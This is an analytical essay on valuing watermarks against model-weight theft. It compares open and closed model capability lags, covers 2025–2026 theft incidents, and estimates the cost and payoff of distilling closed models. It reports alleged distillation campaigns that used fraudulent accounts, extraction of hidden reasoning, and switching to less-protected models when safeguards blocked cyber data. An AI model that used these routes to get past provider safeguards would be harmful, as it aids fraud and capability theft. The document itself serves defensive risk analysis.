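Credit is also at issue in the dispute over Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model from Huawei. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, claim that Huawei derived it from Qwen-2.5 14B, a free model from Alibaba, by upcycling. In upcycling, a developer converts an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and then trains it further. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim in July 2025, saying that it had not built Pangu by further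 training another company's model.

Both companies had published their weights, so Yoon and colleagues could compare them directly. Each layer of a language model has four kinds of matrix for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's entries, which measures how widely the entries vary. This produced four sequences for each model, with one value per layer. They then put the sequences on a common scale and calculated the correlation between each Pangu sequence and its Qwen counterpart. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exactly the same pattern.

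The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. In a wider comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The test also showed strong similarities between Qwen1.5-MoE and the smaller Qwen model that its developers had openly upcycled to make it.

These results make the claim plausible but don't settle it. Correlations within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the variation there to models that share training methods and infrastructure. If similar methods can produce a correlation of 0.9 without copying, 0.927 is less remarkable than the comparison with the 0.3 to 0.7 range suggests. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated models would match this closely by chance.

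There is also no clear evidence that Huawei tried to disguise a model derived from Qwen. Pangu uses a different tokenizer from Qwen, and Huawei claims in its technical documentation to have trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. Even if Huawei did start from Qwen, it could have made both changes to improve the model. Training on that scale would cost far more than anyone would spend on hiding a free model's origin, so we can't use that cost to estimate what Huawei would pay to remove a watermark.

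Qwen-2.5 14B and other capable models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, were free to download. If the claim is true, the benefit of concealment was credit or freedom from licence terms, as in the Llama3-V case, rather than access to a better model.

### Thefts of weights in 2025 and 2026

None of these episodes involved a thief stealing a closed model's weights for profit. No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a finished closed model in 2025 or 2026, although a victim might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders who broke into the company in July 2026 reached internal datasets and credentials.

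The closest case is the October 2026 break-in at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. Fireworks first said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models. In a later statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, it acknowledged "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 林 describes the models as incomplete weights. Fireworks said the evidence pointed to LLMjacking, so the intruders probably wanted computing power and access to models more than the unfinished models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a second intrusion on 24 October, in which attackers reached tens of thousands of files.

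The public record also overrepresents thefts with little disguise. People learned where miqu and Llama3-V came from because the models were available to examine and easy to recognise. A thief who removed the mark, or who used a stolen model in secret, would probably never appear in the record. So the lack of effort in the known cases doesn't show that a reseller or a product company would refuse to pay for removal. For those thieves, the owner has to work out what a stolen model would offer beyond the best one they could download.

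## Measuring the gap to the best open model

An owner can measure what a stolen model would offer beyond a free one, because the owner already has the closed model and can download the open ones. The work has four steps:

1. List the open-weight models that the thief could run.
2. Choose tests that resemble the thief's intended use.
3. Run all the models on those tests under the same conditions. Record the difference in score and the lag, which is how long ago closed models first reached the open model's level.
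4. Date the result, and repeat the comparison when a better open or closed model comes out.

Published comparisons can save much of this work, but their 2026 estimates of the lag range from two to nine months. An owner who uses one of these figures needs to know which models and tests it is based on.

### Which open models the thief could run

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model on general comparisons was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Customers could query it from 23 October, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but Moonshot didn't put the weights on Hugging Face until 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed. During those twelve days, a thief who needed a private copy couldn't have used it in place of a stolen model.

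The model has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each with some loss of precision, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, is a mixture of experts of the same size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that it uses 104 billion weights for each token. This reduces the computation, but the machine still has to store all 2.8 trillion.

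Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes what running Kimi K3 requires. The model's files total about 1.56 terabytes. The non-profit Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerators (chips specialised for AI) for serving it, while vLLM, a widely used program for running models, requires at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips. Smaller open models are noticeably worse. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, Mozilla put the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip 23 points below.

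These requirements matter less to a weight thief than to an ordinary user, because the thief also needs chips to run the stolen model. If the stolen model is as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, a thief who can run one can run the other, and the cost of the chips reduces V and A about equally. Hardware raises the spending limit only when the stolen model is much easier to run than the best open one. The owner knows the closed model's size, so they can check whether this is the case.

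A thief can also rent an open model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). Renting wouldn't suit a thief who needs secrecy, since the provider handles every prompt.

Licences remove fewer models from the list than one might expect. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a similar condition, and Metro Libre reports that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the model's name. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated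 network attack* reports that, for Kimi K3, these conditions don't apply to internal use.

A trading firm, a rival laboratory or a small reseller could therefore use the model legally and for free. A large reseller would have to negotiate terms or break the licence. Breaking it would add an expected penalty to the cost of the alternative and so lower A, but the licence alone is unlikely to stop someone prepared to sell stolen weights.

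### How to compute the lag

The lag is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model and the day the open model's weights became public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) computes this lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Its weights came out 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi.

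The lag of the best open model therefore grows by a day every day, and falls only when somebody publishes a better one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and about 195 days behind when Moonshot published its successor about 100 days later. A model's lag is lowest on the day of its release, so an owner who relies on release-day figures will usually underestimate the lag.

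Release-day lags also vary a lot between models. Raschka found a lag of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, which was the best American open-weight model on 3 December.

Because closed models improve in jumps, the lag can be misleading even when the scores are accurate. Suppose one closed model scores 300 in January and the next scores 340 in May. An open model released in July with a score of 301 lags by two months, because the May model was the first closed model to score higher, even though it is 39 points better. If the open model had scored 299, it would lag by six months. A two-point change in score has changed the lag by four months, which is a good reason to record the difference in score as well.

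The calculation also leaves out the delay between the end of a closed model's training and its release, which extends the lead of a thief who steals the model before release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. It estimates a 114-day delay for Anthropic's Fable, assuming training ended in mid-February.

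The lag is also a rough guide to how long a stolen model will stay ahead. The stolen copy doesn't improve, so its advantage lasts only until somebody publishes an open model that is as good. If open developers keep taking about four months to catch up, a closed model stolen on its release day will be matched by a free one about four months later. But today's lag is measured at capability levels that open developers have already reached, and they may take longer to reach the newest level.

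### Why general estimates disagree

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models*, from October 2025, reported a slightly smaller gap of three months, or 7 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

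Raschka's way of counting gives a longer lag on the same index. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, which is below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The scores are uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is level with the central estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model of that month. Some of the error is probably common to all the models and cancels in comparisons, but a difference of one or two points still means little.

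The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a much larger gap in May 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released the previous month, and found it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI settled on its nine tests, which cover five subjects, before seeing any results.

CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

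pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving each subject equal weight, and converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by more than twelve, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

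DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's results show:

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% |
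| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench | Translating programs between languages | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32% | 71% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics tests, so those tests can't measure how far apart they are. The questions in PortBench and in the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are private, and the open model is more than 30 points behind on both. As Cloutier and colleagues point out, a developer can raise its score on a public test by training a model on very similar tasks. This is much harder when the questions are private. But the largest gap in the table is on the hacking exercises, which are public, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the gaps. The hacking exercises are also hard, which leaves more room for a better model to score higher.

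The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In about two months, CAISI's estimate of the lag had fallen from eight months to six because a better open model had come out.

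How well a model does in daily use is harder to measure. Cloutier and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5 but still preferred Fable for their own work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it, which a thief who took only the weights wouldn't get. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind, probably six, and expected it to do better on tests than in practice. These are opinions, but they suggest that even a careful comparison of test scores may understate the gap for a thief who needs reliable everyday work.

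Trends in the lag are no more reliable than single estimates. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. When he did the same for 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best open model's lag was 93 days. Mozilla's September estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, was 4.4 months.

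The highest recent estimate comes from a late-November Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggested that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months. The estimate was partly a prediction about the effect of American restrictions on chips and distillation. It also relied on the Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index's tests, adding some on which Chinese models did worse.

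Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was thus 72% of Fable 5.2's on one Artificial Analysis index and 92% on the other. Neither percentage measures how much of the closed model's value a thief could get for free from the open model, because that depends on how much more customers would pay for the closed one.

A lag of three to six months fits most of this evidence for a thief who wants a model for general use. Six to eight months is a safer estimate for a thief whose work is more like CAISI's harder tests than like a public exam.

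### When the thief wants one skill

An average score can hide a gap in the skill a thief wants. Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, republished by IT之家, vary greatly by task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work by typing commands, Kimi scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a scientific version of the same test, Kimi scored 38.1% and Astra 68.1%. On ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, Kimi scored 20.7% and Astra 42.4%.

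If these results are accurate, a company that wants a coding assistant would gain little by stealing Opus 5.5, while someone who wants help with scientific computing would gain a lot by stealing Astra. Moonshot had an incentive to choose tests that favored its own model, so the large gaps it reported are more convincing than the small ones.

The best-studied single skill is hacking, which matters most for thefts by states. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in areas such as finding software faults and breaking codes. Some tasks suited a technically minded novice, while the hardest needed an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from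 four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

AISI also ran longer tests in which a model works without help to attack a simulated company network. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not one of the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than lack of hacking skill. But planning ability would also matter to a state that wanted to carry out long attacks.

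AISI's overall estimate of the gap is four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, as a thief might, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Kimi K3 came out a few days later. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 41 recent faults in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far it got towards exploiting each one. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target's machine. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 faults on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the best closed models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack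 once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

The two institutes called these results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from the V8 test alone. But the test conditions suit the question of theft unusually well, because the testers switched off the filters that closed developers place around their models to block dangerous requests. A thief would also run the stolen weights without those filters, so a comparison with the filtered public version would understate the stolen model's usefulness.

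Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest estimate for hacking. It uses a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to hacking, on which the best open model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This gap is at the top of AISI's range, perhaps because closed models improved sharply in the spring. AISI had warned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded.

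Open developers may also hold this skill back. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, the published model solved 81% of the problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. A thief could try to restore the skill by fine-tuning the free model, and the cost of doing so would count against A.

A free model that lags by half a year may still be able to do the job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Somebody who only wanted attacks of that kind would gain little from a better model. An owner should therefore ask both how far behind the best open model is and whether it can already do what the thief needs.

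### If open releases slow down or stop

These figures hold only if developers keep publishing weights, and some have slowed down or stopped. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips. Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the most useful free ones, has not released the weights of its large Qwen 4 model. Google has not published a new generation of its open Gemma models since April. American restrictions on distillation could slow Chinese developers further, to the extent that their models depend on it.

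Other developers are still releasing weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's within two weeks of launching the model, as it had promised, and Amazon released Ergo's on 1 December. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the Chinese company Baidu has released the weights of a new low-cost model. With several companies in two countries releasing weights, a complete stop looks unlikely in the near future. But the lag depends on the best open model, and only a few companies can make a contender for the best.

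A stop in open releases would matter most for closed models that don't exist yet. If no one publishes a better open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro for six months after 3 December 2026, its lag will grow from 93 days to about 275, or nine months. A closed model released then would be worth far more to a thief than today's gap suggests. The owner has to choose the watermark in advance, so the spending limit should allow for a lag of nine months as well as three.

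## Pricing a distilled substitute

A thief who finds the best free model slightly too weak can try to improve it instead of stealing a better one. Developers of closed models sell their models' answers to the public, and anyone can train an open-weight model on those answers. The earlier example in units used invented figures for this kind of training. To replace them with real ones, an owner has to estimate what the answers cost, how much ability they add and what the thief risks by collecting them.

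### How a student learns from answers

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "teacher" for the model that supplies the answers and "student" for the model trained on them. The student usually starts as an open-weight model that can already read, write and reason, so the teacher only has to supply what the student lacks.

Suppose a company wants the student to repair faulty programs. It sends 20,000 faulty programs to the closed model, runs the repaired versions, keeps the ones that work and fine-tunes the student on them. At each point in a repaired program, the student predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the closed model's token more likely. With enough examples, the student gets better at repairing programs it has never seen.

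The teacher can also grade several of the student's answers to a question, and training then makes the student more likely to write answers like the best ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

### Why probabilities teach more than answers

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and in the method Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student model learns to match all those probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, points out that customers can't do this through ordinary queries because developers don't give them the full set of probabilities.

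Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) the student's. With the full probabilities, training minimises

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

at each position, where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With answers alone, it minimises −log q(w), where w is the one token that the teacher happened to write. If the service samples from the teacher's probabilities unchanged, the second quantity equals the first on average, so a distiller with unlimited answers would lose nothing. But answers are expensive, and each one carries much less information.

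For example, a teacher writing a diagnosis might give "influenza" a probability of 60%, "pneumonia" 30% and "malaria" 10%. A student that sees only the teacher's answer gets one word, probably "influenza", instead of all three probabilities. If the student estimates the 30% figure from n answers, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), so getting it down to three percentage points takes about 230 answers from the same starting point. In practice, a student also learns from similar cases, so it won't need that many for every sentence.

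### Anthropic's allegations

Most of the public figures on large-scale distillation come from Anthropic, which sells the model answers that distillers collect and supports American controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleged that three Chinese developers had conducted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

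Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It described this evidence in its post but did not reproduce it there. The alleged campaigns focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. During its campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

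Later allegations involved many more exchanges. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* described a June letter to two American senators alleging 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It's unclear how much of the increase came from heavier use rather than better detection.

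The accused companies have said little in the available press reports. Moonshot declined to comment on an American government advisory making similar accusations in September, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). In that article, Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

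China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory as baseless. It called distillation a neutral method and said American developers had disclosed using it on Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports one such case, in which the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling.

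The estimated price of the answers depends on whether Anthropic counted and attributed the exchanges correctly, which outsiders can't easily check. It doesn't depend on whether the practice is legitimate.

### What the answers would cost

Suppose each exchange produces 5,000 output tokens and a million tokens cost $20. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would then produce 65 billion tokens and cost $1.3 million. The table applies the same assumptions to Anthropic's other figures.

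| Company | Period | Alleged exchanges | Price of answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | $15,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | $340,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | $1.3 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | $340,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | $1.2 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | $2.3 million |
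| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | $15.1 million |

Answer length is the weakest of these assumptions. Interconnects considers 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would raise MiniMax's bill to between $2.6 million and $6.5 million. Even the higher figure is a twelfth of the $78 million reported for training GPT-4.

Training adds to the cost of the answers, but it can be cheap if everything works the first time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses. A student the size of Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights for each token, would need about 4 × 10²² operations to train once on 65 billion tokens. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, training would take about 28,000 chip-hours and cost about $85,000.

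A distiller's first attempt rarely works. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's answers unexpectedly make a student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem in itself. The distiller therefore has to pay skilled staff and repeat the training many times. Filtering also raises the cost. If half the answers fail the distiller's checks, each usable one costs twice as much. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June were allegedly used to clean up answers already collected. The distiller also loses money and time whenever the developer closes an account.

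Some distillers may pay much less than the list price. Anthropic says that services reselling access to Claude often use stolen cards and credentials, and that some also save and sell their customers' exchanges. It also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training. If so, those customers paid for part of the distillation.

### How much ability the money buys

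Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Human raters thought the fine-tuned models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training data didn't cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but little of its knowledge. Starting from a better open model helped more than adding imitation data, and imitating ChatGPT on one specific task worked better than imitating it in general.

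DeepSeek reported a much better result in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. It used R1 to produce most of a set of about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several open Qwen and Llama models on them. The 32-billion-weight Qwen student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model with extensive reinforcement learning instead. At 5,000 tokens an answer and $20 per million tokens, 800,000 answers would cost $80,000.

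DeepSeek had a big advantage over a thief because it owned the teacher model, R1, and could train its students on R1's full reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. Mathematics also suits distillation, because a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. A thief who sees only final answers, or who wants an ability that is harder to check, should expect a smaller gain.

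The 2026 estimates are mostly judgements, and they disagree. Anthropic says distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the alleged campaigns collected, but it doesn't say by how much. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. It puts the combined output of the other two February campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. For comparison, the open model Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on a dataset of 20 billion tokens.

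Even so, Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese developers' progress or that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag. Much of the best models' ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts and can't use another model's answers instead. A teacher can grade the attempts, but the distiller still needs the computing power to produce them, which is a serious constraint for some developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

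Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model. Existing open models provide a rough check. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, so if Moonshot did collect 23 million exchanges, they weren't enough to close the gap. They may have narrowed it, but nobody knows how far behind Moonshot would have been without them.

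An owner can get a better estimate by distilling its own model. It would fine-tune copies of the best open-weight model on 10,000, 100,000 and a million of its own model's answers, in the form that customers receive, and run each copy on the tests it used to measure the capability gap. This would show what share of the gap each amount of data closes. A skilled laboratory might do better than the owner's first attempt, so the owner should try several methods.

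### Hidden reasoning and blocked accounts

Closed developers now try to keep their models' reasoning from customers because it is useful training data. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful to a distiller than the full text. Anthropic says that several Chinese laboratories still found ways to extract the full text. It has responded by restricting how reasoning can move between accounts and conversations, and by training filters to recognise extraction attempts.

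In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's defences had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will last.

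If distillers were still spending as much as before, each token of reasoning would now cost them 10 to 100 times more. The $1.3 million campaign would cost between $13 million and $130 million, and at the top of that range it would no longer be cheap compared with training. But the fall may also mean that some distillers left Claude for other sources, in which case it is weak evidence about the price. Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September.

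A distiller can switch to a less protected teacher. Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract hacking ability from Claude Fable, found that the safeguards got in the way, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. A thief who wants general ability therefore needs only one good teacher with weak defences, and the owner can't control how well other companies protect their models.

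A thief can't distil a model without access to its answers. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Someone who could steal an unreleased model would have to distil the substitute from an older one. The filters on a public model also make distillation less attractive to a state that wants a hacking tool, although Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities from general reasoning even when the answers it learns from barely mention the subject.

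### Legal and political risk

Distilling a model without permission usually breaks the developer's terms of service, but it is harder to prosecute than stealing the weights. LawAI, a research institute, explains that trade-secret law protects only information its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. A developer would have a stronger case if the distiller used many coordinated accounts to learn more than an ordinary customer could, or extracted the model's full hidden reasoning.

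Just Security argues that American computer-fraud law may fit better, because the alleged campaigns used false credentials to get around access restrictions. It acknowledges that American prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China, so it recommends export restrictions first, with sanctions on individuals and eventually whole companies if distillation continues. In its view, companies that distil successfully currently face almost no legal or commercial penalty.

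The history of enforcement supports that view. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced no lawsuits when it made its accusations in February. Interconnects reports that developers have taken no action against smaller model builders who broke similar terms. Z.ai had been on the American export blacklist since January 2025 for other reasons, so the threat of listing could hardly have deterred it from the campaigns that Anthropic alleges in 2026.

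When pricing a distilled substitute, an owner should assume a small expected penalty for a distiller in China today, and a larger one if the United States adopts sanctions. An American company with customers and assets has more to lose from a lawsuit, but a distiller that sends a few thousand ordinary-looking requests is much harder to notice than one that sends 151 million.

### Marks that pass to the student

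A distiller may also copy a watermark without realising it. If the developer watermarks the text of every answer by favouring tokens on a secret list, a student trained on those answers may learn to favour the same tokens. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* by training models on watermarked answers and checking what the students wrote.

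They measured the strength of the watermark with a z-score, which compares the number of listed tokens in a text with the number expected by chance:

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the length of the text in tokens, s is the number of those tokens that are on the list, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list. In one of their examples, the teacher's text scored about 20 and the student's about 6, above the detection threshold of 4. In a 1,000-token text with half the vocabulary on the list, chance would produce about 500 listed tokens. A score of 20 corresponds to about 816 listed tokens, a score of 6 to about 595, and the threshold of 4 to about 563.

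The student had lost most of the mark, but an owner can make up for this by collecting more text. If the student keeps using listed tokens at the same rate, z grows with the square root of T, so four times as much text would raise z from 6 to 12. But a distiller can dilute the mark by rewording the answers or mixing in data from other sources. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried favouring a short list of specific words, and particular grammatical forms, hoping to make the mark more robust or harder to notice.

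Marks that depend on a trigger are less likely to pass to a student. A distiller who collects answers about programming will never ask about the heroine of *The Salt Ledger*, so the student won't learn to reply "Oda Brandt". If a suspect model gives that reply, it would suggest that someone copied the weights. A positive test for a text watermark could mean that someone either stole the model or trained on its answers. It could even implicate an innocent company that downloaded an open-weight model without knowing its developer had distilled it from the owner's. An owner who marks both text and weights should therefore use separate keys and treat a match on the text alone as weak evidence of stolen weights.

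### When the free model is the better alternative

Distillation is worth the trouble only if the improvement is worth more than the cost and the risk. If F is the value of the free model, g is the share of the gap in value that distillation closes, C is its cost and r is the expected penalty, the thief should distil only when

g(V − F) > C + r

In the earlier example, V is 100 and F is 85, a gap of 15. Distillation costs 4 and carries a penalty of 1, so it is worthwhile only if it closes more than a third of the gap. The distilled model is worth 93, so it closes 8/15 of the gap, or about 53%. If better defences raised the cost from 4 to 8, distillation would have to close more than 60%. The thief would then do better with the free model, so A would fall from 88 to 85 and B would rise from 7 to 10.

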